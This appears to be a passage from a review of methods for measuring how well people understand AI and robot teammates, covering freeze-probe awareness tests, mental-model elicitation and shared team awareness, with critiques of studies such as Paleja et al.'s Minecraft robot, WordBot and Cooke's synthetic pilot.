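The Army aviators' results make it hard to separate what the display taught them from how much it distracted them. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied these effects in separate experiments. In one, people only watched an AI teammate and answered questions about it, and in the other, people worked with the same teammate under time pressure.

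### A teammate that shows its decision tree

The teammate was a simulated robot in Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and build with blocks. The robot and a human player had to complete a house made of 89 objects. The robot could chop wood, mine stone and make tools, and it left spare materials in a shared chest, but only the human could build.

A decision tree chose the robot's actions. The robot checked one condition, then a second that depended on the first result, to reach one of four endpoints. For example, it might check whether wood was running low and then whether the human was crafting something. It used a similar tree to infer what the human was doing. The robot used a different action tree in each of the build's five phases. Paleja and colleagues wrote all the trees by hand, as stand-ins for the readable models that some machine-learning methods produce, so they had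 an exact answer key. They might not have had one for a robot that had learned its behaviour.

The study compared three displays. One gave no information about the robot's decisions. Another gave short phrases for the robot's action and its guess about what the human was doing, such as "Mine Cobblestone" and "Human is Chopping". The fullest showed both trees with the active branches highlighted. With every display, viewers could also see the game from the robot's and the human's positions.

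Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the video stopped for a SAGAT test, with three multiple-choice questions per level drawn from a larger pool:

| Level | Examples of what the questions asked |
|---|---|
| Perception | What is the robot doing? How much wood is in the chest? How many planks are on the house? |
| Comprehension | Can the robot chop birch wood under its current strategy? Does it consider the wood in the chest when it decides? |
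| Projection | What will the robot do next if the human carries on as now? What would make it mine cobblestone? |

The displays made no significant difference to perception. The phrases improved comprehension, and the trees improved it further. Only the trees significantly improved projection compared with no explanation.

The perception result isn't surprising, because the phrases could help with only two of the twelve questions in the pool, the ones about what the robot and the human were doing. For the other ten, people had to count materials, and most of those questions concern the scene. The comprehension and projection questions are all about the robot, so this study tests agent awareness much more directly than the RoboLeader experiments do.

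The gain in comprehension has the same weakness as the first squad-robot result. The trees showed every factor the robot considered, while the phrases showed none. The questions were also true-or-false, so a guess was right half the time, and none were about why the robot had just done something. A viewer could know that the robot considers both the wood supply and the human's activity without knowing which one had led it to mine stone.

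Projection requires more thought, since viewers may have to remember the tree and apply it to the current situation. But only one of the six projection questions asked what the robot would do next. Four asked which conditions would lead to a particular action, and viewers could read many of those conditions off the trees. Paleja and colleagues report a single projection score, so the trees may have helped people predict the robot or just memorise its rules.

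### When people had a house to build

For the other experiment, Paleja and colleagues recruited 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Each built the house alone and then three times with the robot, once per display. The players believed they were working with three different robots, though all three had the same program. For half the players, the explanations covered only the robot's choice of action, not its guess about the human.

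The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the players into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices". Novices finished faster with the phrases than with the trees or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the display included the robot's guess about the player. Yet players overall rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot that explained nothing. Their workload ratings didn't differ significantly between displays.

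Paleja and colleagues left freeze probes out of this experiment because interruptions could have affected the building times, so they don't know what either group understood about the robot. They suggest that experts could already guess what a helpful robot would do, so reading about it took time and helped them little. That may be right, but perhaps the experts understood the robot well and spent time steering it, since they learned from the explanations that its actions depended on theirs.

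The researchers also chose the split between experts and novices after seeing the data, and both groups were small. The idea that explanations help novices and hinder experts is worth retesting with a split chosen in advance.

### Measuring how much an explanation tells

A phrase and a tree differ in layout as well as in detail, so comparing them can't show how much detail is too much. Sanneman and colleagues varied the detail in measured steps. In one of their tasks, a reward function gave each square of a five-by-five grid a value between −1 and 1. Their explanation was a map that merged the 25 squares into at most eight regions and gave each region a single value. They described each map with two numbers:

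complexity = I(X;Z)

distortion = average of (true reward − reward predicted from the region)²

X is the square and Z is its region. Their mutual information, I(X;Z), is the number of bits of information the region provides about the square. If the whole grid is one region, the complexity is 0. Eight regions of about equal size give roughly 3 bits, and 25 single-square regions would give 4.6.

Distortion depends on which squares the map puts together. Suppose there are only four squares, worth 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1, and the map gives each region its average value:

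| Regions | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 bits | 0.82 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 1 with −1, and 0.8 with −0.8 | 1 bit | 0.82 |

The last two maps have the same complexity, but only one is any use. To find the useful ones, Sanneman and colleagues used a method called the information bottleneck, which looks for the regions that maximise

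I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

Y is the reward, so the first term is the map's informativeness, the number of bits of information the region gives about the reward. β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity, and raising it makes the method merge more squares. The researchers analyzed distortion instead of informativeness because distortion counts large errors more heavily than small ones. They also made deliberately bad maps, for example by grouping squares by column, so that complexity and distortion could vary separately.

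Participants in the online survey had to rank the squares by importance and then choose the most rewarding path from a start square to a goal. Importance meant how far a square's value was from zero, so a square worth −1 ranked equal with one worth 1. The researchers scored the rankings by applying the overlap score to pairwise comparisons of squares. They scored the paths as follows:

path score = 1 − (best − chosen) / (best − worst)

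If the best path earns 6, the worst earns −2 and the participant's earns 4, the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

The researchers analysed 45 people's answers for two versions of the grid. In one, the squares had random values, and in the other, values fell steadily with distance from one square. People ranked the squares less accurately (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97) and chose worse paths (−0.68 and −0.63) as the map became more distorted. Workload rose with complexity for the random grid (0.53), but the rise for the other version (0.23) wasn't significant.

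A second task, in which rewards were assigned to colours, gave weaker results, and the paths people chose showed no clear relationship with distortion. To choose a path, people had to look up each colour on one chart and apply what they found to another, and some chose the best path by luck. Workload rose with complexity in both tasks in an analysis that allowed for individual differences.

Much of the −0.97 correlation was inevitable, so it may overstate how well the maps worked. The map stayed in view, and someone who copied a misleading map perfectly would still get the ranking wrong, so the ranking scores depend heavily on attainable awareness. The workload result is more informative because nothing in the scoring guaranteed it. The understanding questions all concern what the agent values, but no agent was acting while people answered, and people had nothing to remember.

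### Explaining the robots after the mission

A designer can also save explanations for when the operator isn't busy. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tried this with 66 people, each supervising two simulated ground vehicles. The vehicles drove past minor obstacles, slowed for caution signs, and stopped to ask for help at stop signs. They also flagged objects that looked like search targets, and the supervisor had to correct their mistakes. In between, participants counted objects in still images.

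After the first mission, an experimenter reviewed four episodes from it with each participant. One group saw the episodes in the virtual spectator interface, a replay that used coloured outlines to show whether a vehicle was driving itself, slowing, stopped or under human control, and coloured the road by level of hazard. A second group watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third heard only a description. Everyone then did a second mission on a new map.

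Each mission paused five times for three questions about each vehicle, one on perception, one on comprehension and one on projection. Each correct answer earned one point, for a maximum of 30. Dallas and colleagues describe the questions only by level, so a comprehension question might have asked why a vehicle had stopped, or only what state it was in.

In this design, everyone used the same screen during the missions, so no group had answers on its display that the others lacked. The replay showed no clear benefit. Average scores rose from 22 to 24 overall, but this could be due to practice, since no group went without a review. The average improvement was 19 per cent with the replay, 10 per cent with the recording and 20 per cent with the description, and these differences weren't significant (p = 0.64).

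The abstract nevertheless claims that the replay improved awareness more than the other reviews did. The claim is based on the 28 people who scored below average on the first mission. They improved by 72 per cent with the replay, 22 per cent with the recording and 42 per cent with the description, but even these differences weren't significant (p = 0.10). Percentages also exaggerate gains from a low starting point. A six-point gain is a 75 per cent improvement for someone who starts at 8 points, but only 27 per cent for someone who starts at 22.

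### Keeping track of twenty robots

Supervisors of larger groups can't follow every robot individually. In the search task with 20 robots, Wattearachchi and colleagues gave 31 people both SAGAT and the SART self-rating. Each person did three five-minute searches, one each with scattered, moving and spreading hazards, then repeated all three.

Of the 25 facts in the goal analysis, 17 concern the robots' positions, movements or condition, and the others concern the target, the hazards and the time. None concerns why the robots move as they do, although the control method provides the reasons. Each robot is drawn towards the places where it and nearby robots have measured the strongest signal. An experimenter could therefore ask an operator why a cluster of robots had turned east, and check the answer against the signals those robots recorded.

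Performance changed considerably between the two attempts. The robots' median distance from the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 units with scattered hazards but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 with moving hazards. Neither the total SAGAT score nor the total SART score changed significantly. On the individual parts of SART, however, participants reported that they understood the scattered and spreading hazards better the second time, mainly because these were more familiar, and that they found the moving hazards more demanding.

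On the second attempt, people with higher SAGAT and SART scores tended to get the robots closer to the target. Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that the robots' position is a reliable indicator of awareness. But the distance to the target can quadruple without a detectable change in either score, so it is a poor substitute for asking operators questions.

These correlations also do not show that SAGAT and SART measure the same thing. If each correlated at 0.6 with performance, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

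### From five drones to fifteen

In the *FleetScape* study, Xu and colleagues asked both about the progress of the inspection, which mostly concerns the scene, and about the drones themselves. The six pilots' average results on the drone questions, with their ratings and the work done, were as follows:

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: how many drones have stopped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
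| Comprehension: why each one stopped | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Projection: how many will stop in the next minute | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Workload (Bedford scale, 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' knowledge of which drones had stopped, and why, fell sharply between five and ten drones but no further at fifteen. Part of the fall may have come from harder questions, because the simulator produced more satellite-signal failures in larger fleets and pilots had more stopped drones to remember. Their SART self-ratings fell too, which suggests that they realised they were losing track, although these ratings would have fallen anyway because the task became more demanding.

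The fleet as a whole covered more of the site as the pilots' awareness of it fell. Multiplying the last row by the number of drones gives totals of about 198, 382 and 482 of the site's 532 points. Coverage per drone fell, probably in part because the largest fleet was running out of points to inspect.

This may partly reflect a sensible change of strategy. One pilot described rerouting drones to finish the smaller buildings first when there were few drones, but concentrating on safety when there were many. A pilot who mostly responds to alerts has less reason to remember what every drone is doing. Another pilot wanted to know in advance which surface each drone would inspect, to know where to look, but none of the six SAGAT questions covered where a drone would go next.

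### Short missions and few possible actions

The missions in all the freeze-probe experiments lasted between five and roughly fifteen minutes. Participants saw the task from the beginning and were interrupted every few minutes, so they never had to reconstruct a long stretch of work they had missed. The simulators let the experimenters freeze the agents along with the display, and supplied the correct answers about the agents' state.

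The agents also had few possible actions. A ground vehicle mostly carried on, slowed or stopped. An inspection drone went to a nearby unfinished surface unless it was interrupted, such as by a low battery or a lost signal. The Minecraft robot had nine basic abilities, and each of its trees led to at most four of them. A person can learn to predict such agents from a few rules, and an experimenter can list every possible next action in a multiple-choice question.

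An agent that can type any command into a computer has no fixed list of possible actions. The experimenter would have to invent the wrong options, and a user who knew little about the agent could score well because those options were implausible.

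## Mental models: interviews, drawings and prediction tests

An operator who has learned the wrong rules for predicting an agent can watch it closely and still be surprised. Suppose two soldiers see the supply robot stop at the edge of a field. One believes it stops only when it needs help, and walks over to it. The other believes it also stops to let the squad catch up, and carries on. Both would correctly answer a probe about what the robot was doing, but they expect it to do different things next. The captain of Asiana Flight 214 had a similar wrong belief about his automatic throttle.

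The soldiers differ in their mental models, their lasting beliefs about how the robot works. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, define mental models as what people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. They worried that a looser definition would lead researchers to conclude only that people must know something to do their jobs, and admitted that their own didn't entirely solve this problem. Their definition is still useful because experimenters can test description, explanation and prediction separately.

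They also doubted that anyone could capture a person's whole model. People may think about one machine in several ways, sometimes in pictures that they can't easily put into words. Air traffic controllers, for example, struggled to describe their "picture" of the traffic. People may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear. In one study, process-control operators said they would do one thing and then did another.

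Inferring a mental model from behaviour also has a weakness, which is that it can be hard to tell what the model contains. Rouse and Morris describe an experiment by Kessel and Wickens in which people learned either by controlling a system manually or by monitoring an automatic controller. Those who had controlled it manually were better at monitoring it later. The two kinds of training presumably produced different mental models, but the scores reveal little about what was in them.

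### Eliciting a model and scoring it

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven ways to elicit a mental model. For each of the main ones, the table gives a way to score the results against an expert's model and a way the method could create the belief it is supposed to reveal.

| Method | What the participant does | How to score it | How it could create a belief |
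|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Talks while working with the agent | Sort the remarks by topic and check each claim | A request to keep talking prompts a theory from someone who had none |
| Teach-back | Explains how the agent works | Count the claims that match an expert's | The participant works out the explanation while giving it |
| Diagram or concept map | Draws boxes and labelled arrows | Treat each arrow as a claim and count matches | An unconnected box looks wrong, so the participant adds an arrow |
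| Card sorting | Groups cards that name parts or concepts | Compare the groups with an expert's | The cards name factors the participant had never considered |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the explanation closest to his or her own belief | Rank the options by how close they are to the truth | A plausible option replaces a vague belief |
| Prediction | Says what the agent will do, why, and how confidently | Compare with what it does, and mark the reason separately | Seeing the result teaches the participant the rule |

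In the glitch detector task, which is closely related to the nearest-neighbour task, participants look for errors that the experimenter has planted in an explanation. This tests whether they can tell a nearly correct explanation from a correct one. The experimenter also has to penalise false alarms, as when scoring an operator's list of faults.

Card sorting gives the least information about how an agent behaves. Someone who puts "low battery" and "detour" in the same group may think that the low battery causes the detour, or that the detour drains the battery.

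To score a teach-back or a diagram, the researcher can break it down into propositions, or single claims. Hoffman and colleagues do this with an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control and count six, such as "the control unit calculates the car's speed". They suggest calculating what percentage of the propositions in a user's explanation also appear in the expert's, as a sign of how complete the user's model is. Read literally, that percentage measures accuracy. Suppose a user states three propositions and two of them match the expert's:

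accuracy = 2/3 = 67 per cent

completeness = 2/6 = 33 per cent

Researchers should report both accuracy and completeness, because a cautious user who stated only one proposition, and stated it correctly, would score 100 per cent for accuracy but 17 per cent for completeness.

Explaining a system also improves people's understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how well they understand a complicated machine until they have to explain it. The improvement is useful in training but complicates measurement. If an experimenter asks for a teach-back before and after showing people a new display, some of the gain may come from the first teach-back. A comparison group that explains the agent twice without seeing the display would show how much.

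Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because the results can disagree. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams were no better at predicting the system. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. As a shortcut, they also suggest testing the mental models of 10 to 12 participants and, if these match performance, measuring only performance in later studies. That is too few people to justify dropping the mental model tests. If the two scores correlated at 0.5 among 12 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8.

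### Being satisfied with an explanation

Asking people whether an explanation satisfied them is much quicker. Hoffman and colleagues provide a scale on which users rate whether they understand the explanation, whether it has enough detail and so on. In a test of the scale, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00.

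Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but the evidence is weak. The difference missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (they report p < 0.08), and the test statistic they printed, 0.455, doesn't fit that p-value, though 4.55 would. The bad explanations were partly wrong, but they were also sparse and padded with irrelevant details. The volunteers may have marked them down for being badly written, so the test doesn't show that people would rate a fluent but false explanation poorly.

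Their curiosity checklist may be more useful for finding faults in a mental model. Users who ask for an explanation tick their reasons, such as wanting to know what the AI will do next or being surprised by what it did. A surprise shows where the user's mental model led them to a wrong prediction. Like the pilots' questionnaires, though, the checklist can't record wrong predictions that nobody noticed.

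### What players believed about a word-game partner

In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) compared people's beliefs about an AI partner, WordBot, with how it played. WordBot gives one-word hints, and the human player guesses the target word. It learned the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

Gero and colleagues analysed WordBot's games as well as its design, because a description of the design alone would have made a poor answer key. WordBot has access to a database with plenty of facts about Paris, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". In the games, 35 per cent of its hints about places were bad, compared with 11 per cent of those about food.

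Eleven IBM recruits first played with WordBot while thinking aloud, alone or in pairs. Of 100 relevant remarks, 18 expressed confusion or mistrust about an unexpected move. Some players made excuses for hints that were clearly useless, while others blamed the AI for hints they had misunderstood. Players often changed their minds about WordBot when they learned the target word. Pairs had a natural reason to talk, but one player could easily have adopted the other's theory of how WordBot worked.

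The researchers used these remarks to write a survey, which 89 people recruited online answered after playing five or ten rounds. They then divided the players into winners and losers at the median number of wins. The table gives each group's average agreement with the survey statements:

| Statement about WordBot | Winners | Losers | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts hints after wrong guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | Rarely does |
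| Remembers past games | 3.6 | 4.4 | Does not |
| Gives many antonyms | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11 per cent of the time |
| Gives many synonyms | 5.0 | 5.1 | 29 per cent of the time |
| Knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | Knows nothing about it |
| Knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | Limited knowledge |
| Knows about food | 4.4 | 4.8 | Decent knowledge |

Only the differences in the first three rows were significant. Gero and colleagues conclude that people who won more often had more accurate models and that losers overestimated WordBot's abilities. But the losers agreed more with all seven statements, including the one about food, where WordBot was fairly good. Some may simply have been more inclined to agree with any statement. To check for this, the survey could have included false statements that understated WordBot's abilities, such as "It considers only one meaning of a word".

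Even if the losers did have worse models, those models may not be why they lost. A player who thinks each hint responds to the last wrong guess will misread the hints, which would make losing more likely. But losing could also lead to a worse model, because a player who wins after one or two guesses has little reason to wonder whether WordBot adjusts its hints. People who played ten rounds gave much the same answers as those who played five, so practice had no detectable effect.

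### Describing an agent and predicting it

Gero and colleagues didn't ask players to predict a hint, so they couldn't tell whether people with accurate beliefs could use those beliefs to make predictions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could both describe an agent and predict its actions. The 124 participants, all students who had never taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank had to attack one of the objects around it, such as a fort or another tank. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

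Before each of the agent's 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they expected it to attack and gave a reason. They then saw the agent's choice and any explanation of it. Participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new one, whereas viewers of the Minecraft robot's decision trees could read answers off the display.

The study tested two kinds of explanation. Reward bars showed how many points of each type the agent expected from each possible attack. Saliency maps highlighted the objects that most affected those estimates. The researchers identified these objects by changing one thing at a time, such as turning a large fort into a small one. One group saw the bars, another the maps, a third both, and a control group neither.

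After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler insights and deducted a few for mistakes. Two researchers scored a fifth of the descriptions independently and agreed 90 per cent of the time.

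People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group did (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of roughly 23 points. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. The bars did make one of the four ideas easier to pick up, because they showed the points the agent was trying to maximise. Of the 46 people who mentioned that goal, 36 had seen the bars.

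The prediction results were less encouraging. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the people who saw both explanations were the least accurate of the four groups, and the control group was the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues think the extra information overwhelmed people. That may be right, but they picked out these decisions after seeing the results. If all four groups were equally good at predicting, chance would still produce this pattern in at least three of the 14 decisions about one time in ten.

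There is better evidence that the explanations took a lot of effort. Anderson and colleagues write in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an earlier report of the experiment, that people with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Most decisions had an eight-minute limit. People who saw the reward bars also rated the task as more mentally demanding than those who saw only the maps did.

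Decision 6 shows that a belief that would earn points in a written description can still lead to a wrong prediction. One participant given both explanations wrote that the agent attacks enemies with more health, which matches the fourth idea in the scoring scheme, and predicted the wrong target. A participant in the control group chose the right target because it had the *lowest* health of the enemies, though this reasoning would not have earned points in a description.

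This happened partly because the four ideas were the principles the designers wanted the agent to follow, whereas the predictions were scored against what it did. The four ideas also didn't cover some of the agent's habits. For example, it ignored enemy tanks, even when one was threatening a friendly city, unless a tank was the only enemy. An answer key for descriptions should be based on the agent's behaviour, as WordBot's was. Otherwise, a participant can get full marks for a description that doesn't match what the agent does.

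But the descriptions also revealed knowledge that the predictions would have missed. Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted a penalty for harming friends even when it attacked an enemy. This fault was left over from its training, when it sometimes attacked at random. The trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other choice, so someone could predict its attacks well without discovering the fault.

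### What users expect of language-model agents

Researchers have started to ask similar questions about language-model agents. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Most participants used chatbots often but had not used agents like these. Participants thought aloud, and the interviewer periodically asked what they believed was happening and what they expected next. One of the five main problems the researchers found was a mismatch between what the agents could do and what users thought they could do.

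Those two questions are close to freeze probes, but their aim was to find usability problems, not to score people's knowledge. A researcher could score the answers by comparing each user's expectation with the agent's next recorded action. Manus's detailed action log would make this easier, though users would have to answer before they could read the next action. A user who correctly expects the agent to open a flight-search site next may still be wrong about whether it will ask before paying, so some questions should cover situations that haven't come up yet.

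### Changing the conditions

People can often operate a system well without a good model of it. In Kieras and Bovair's *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, participants had to figure out how to operate a device, and only some had learned how it worked. Both groups arrived at similarly correct procedures, so the procedures alone would hardly have shown who had a model. The participants with a model inferred the steps almost immediately, while the others used trial and error.

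A better mental model doesn't guarantee better behaviour. *The Cognitive Psychology* describes a study by Norman in which people kept up old habits with calculators after learning that the habits were unnecessary. In an experiment by Broadbent, people's ability to control a simulated transport system was unrelated to how well they knew the relationships between its variables.

The experimenter can separate people who understand an agent from those who have only memorised its usual behaviour by changing a condition that affects the agent's decisions and asking for another prediction. The inspection drones in *FleetScape*, for example, go to the unfinished surface with the fewest drones on it, or to the closest one if several are tied.

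Suppose a drone is 10 metres from an unfinished north wall and 30 metres from an unfinished east wall, with no other drones nearby. Ana believes that drones always go to the closest wall. Ben knows the full rule. Both correctly predict that the drone will go north. The experimenter then places a second drone at the north wall and asks again. Ana still says north, but Ben correctly says east.

One change may not be enough. Carl believes that a drone never joins another at the same wall and will wait if every wall is occupied. He gets the first two questions right, but a third, with one drone at each wall, exposes his mistake:

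| Drones already at the walls | Ana | Ben | Carl | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | North | North | North | Goes north |
| One at the north wall | North | East | East | Goes east |
| One at each wall | North | North | Waits | Goes north |

Ana and Carl both score two out of three, but they have different misconceptions. Ana also gets the third question right for the wrong reason. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people to justify their predictions, which can reveal such cases. The experimenter could ask a few pilot participants to think aloud to find common misconceptions, then choose conditions in which each misconception leads to a wrong answer. The experimenter should withhold the results until participants have answered every question, to avoid teaching them the rule.

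Hoffman and colleagues also recommend asking for a confidence rating, which Anderson and colleagues left out to save time. A common way to score confidence is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is not. If Ana is 90 per cent sure, wrongly, that the drone will go north in the second case, her penalty is 0.9² = 0.81. If she is only 60 per cent sure, it is 0.36. The lower penalty is appropriate because a supervisor who has doubts is more likely to check where the drone is going.

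## Team measures: do the human and the agent hold the same picture?

The tests described so far compare one person's answers with a record of the truth. A supply robot also has a picture of the situation, which an experimenter can check against the same record. Suppose headquarters moves the rally point. The soldier may have the new location when the robot doesn't, the robot may have it when the soldier doesn't, or both may still be heading for the old one. Testing only the soldier can't show whether the robot has the new location.

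### What both members need to know

Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, distinguish two properties of a team. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member knows what they need to know for their own job. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things they both need to know. In an F-15E fighter, for example, the pilot and the weapons officer each keep track of much that doesn't concern the other, but both need to know where the target is and when the officer will release the weapons. If the officer releases them without the pilot knowing, the pilot may not turn away in time to escape the explosion.

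The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that the team member who needs a piece of knowledge must have it, even if another member already does. For example, a robot's map of a minefield can protect a soldier only if the soldier has seen it.

Two team members can also agree and both be wrong. Endsley and Jones consider this the most dangerous state, because no disagreement prompts anyone to check. An F-15E crew who share the same mistaken idea of their position may discover the error only when an alarm warns them of a mountain.

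### An example with twenty questions

Suppose an experimenter pauses the exercise and gets answers from both the soldier and the robot to 20 questions, all about things they both need to know. The soldier is right on 14, the robot on 16, and both on 12. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, use a list of five possible outcomes that Jones and Endsley published in 2002. The answers might fall into it like this:

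| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 12 |
| Only the soldier right | 2 |
| Only the robot right | 4 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 1 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1 |

The experimenter can summarise these results in two ways:

shared correct awareness = 12/20 = 0.60

raw agreement = (12 + 1)/20 = 0.65

Raw agreement counts the shared mistake as a success. If the mistake is about the rally point's location, the team scores 0.65 when the human and the agent are both heading for the same wrong place, but would score only 0.60 if one of them knew the right location.

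Shared correct awareness avoids this problem but treats the other eight questions alike. The robot could help the soldier with four of them by showing what it knows. The soldier could correct the robot on two, if the interface allows this, as the two-way version of the SAT model proposes. Neither could help the other with the last two.

Both numbers also depend on how much each member knows individually. With 14 and 16 right answers out of 20, the soldier and the robot must both be right on at least 10 questions and can both be right on at most 14. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 questions on average. A score of 12 is therefore about what to expect from a pair that had never exchanged any information. Experimenters testing whether a display brings the two pictures closer together should also report the individual scores.

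Saner and colleagues count awareness as shared only if it is also accurate. For each pair of people and each question, they calculate:

similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two people's scores on the question, and the similarity is 0 if both scores are 0. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the formula gives 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise, so the average in the example is again 0.60.

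But most of Saner and colleagues' questions covered several rescue incidents at once, so people could be partly right. Suppose there are four incidents. One person knows the threat level for only the first two, and the other knows it for only the last two. Both score 0.5, which gives a similarity of 1, although they have no correct answer in common. Two people who each got a tenth of the answers right would also have a similarity of 1.

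This may have affected their main result. They studied 17 service members training to coordinate rescues from four separate teams, one of which was supposed to act as a hub. They expected pairs closely connected to the hub to share more awareness, but pairs further from it shared more. Some of those distant pairs may have known the same amount about different incidents.

### Compatible pictures

Identical answers from the human and the agent may be the wrong goal. In *Is it really better to share?*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues consider whether team members hold one common picture or different but compatible ones. They build on the theory in Stanton et al.'s *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, which treats awareness as a property of the whole system, including its machines. For example, a soldier and a robot may both use the arrival time, the soldier to decide when to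 break cover and the robot to choose a speed.

Researchers study this by drawing a propositional network, a diagram that links concepts into short statements such as "obstacle blocks road". They can mark which team members use each part of the network at each stage of a task. Sørensen (2012), in *Distributed Situation Awareness*, found that teams' distributed awareness correlated strongly with how well they did their tasks. Better teams also communicated more, so we can't tell from the correlation alone whether awareness or communication improved their performance.

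Endsley and Jones don't want members to share everything either, so the disagreement with them is only about the facts that both members need. Suppose the robot's record has the battery at 20 per cent, while the soldier would say that the robot can reach the rally point but can't carry water back. This fails under an answer key that requires the same answer, but passes under a key for compatible awareness if the soldier's conclusion follows from the robot's figure and is enough for the soldier's job.

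The human's and the agent's pictures can be compatible and still both be wrong. If the battery sensor is faulty, the soldier may draw a sensible conclusion from a false reading, so the experimenter still needs a record of the true battery level. *State-of-Science*, a review of individual, team and system models, recommends choosing the model to suit the problem.

### A synthetic pilot

Nancy Cooke's research group measures what team members do together instead of comparing what they know. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) summarises the group's theory of interactive team cognition, according to which a team's communication and coordination *are* its thinking. Members may have all the right knowledge between them and still fail because nobody passes it on in time.

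The group tested this theory with three-member teams that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator planned the route, the pilot controlled height and speed, and the photographer operated the camera. For each target, the navigator had to send information to the pilot, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good. The team members communicated by text chat.

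In one experiment every pilot was human, but the researchers told half the teams that theirs was synthetic. Those teams' navigators and photographers gave the pilot more suggestions, liked working with the pilot more, and reported less workload in the later missions. Measures of interaction therefore depend partly on what people believe about a teammate.

The next experiment used a real synthetic pilot, built with ACT-R, a system for simulating human thought. Thirty teams flew five 40-minute missions each. Their pilot was the synthetic one, an untrained participant, or a researcher who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. The average results were as follows:

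| | Synthetic pilot | Untrained human | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance (from 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at targets (from 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Coordination, as rated by observers (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates between members | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The synthetic pilot's teams performed about as well overall as the untrained humans' teams, with no significant difference, but were less efficient at the targets. The researcher's teams did best on every measure. These results support the idea that a pilot's communication matters a great deal, whether the pilot is a person or a program. But the researcher also knew the task much better than the untrained pilots, so the results don't show that coordination matters more than knowledge.

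Cooke and colleagues conclude that teams with the synthetic pilot relied more on requesting information than on volunteering it, which fits the low number of status updates. They also note that the other teams asked fewer questions about one another's status as they gained practice, while teams with the synthetic pilot did not. But teams with the synthetic pilot asked only 5.5 such questions in the first mission, compared with 14.2 and 17.9 in the other groups, so their number had much less room to fall. People also had to follow a template when writing to the synthetic pilot because it couldn't handle the full range of ordinary English, and this may have discouraged conversation.

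In four missions, the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with its teammates. The researchers treated the scores from those missions as missing and estimated them statistically. That is reasonable for judging how the pilot performs when it works, but it removes the cases in which its human teammates most needed to notice that something was wrong.

### Unexpected obstacles

To test team awareness, the group put "roadblocks" into the missions, such as a target nobody had planned for, and measured whether the members who needed to respond noticed the change and dealt with it in time. By this measure, teams with the synthetic pilot did about as well as those with an untrained human, and worse than those with the researcher.

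Lematta (2019) describes a later ten-mission experiment in which the roadblocks included failures of the automation and of the synthetic pilot. This time a trained researcher imitated the synthetic pilot. In an automation failure, one member's screen might show the wrong distance to the target, so the team had to compare information to discover the error. As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the pilot's failures. Perhaps people learned to check their screens against each other while growing used to leaving the pilot alone, although the later pilot failures may simply have been harder.

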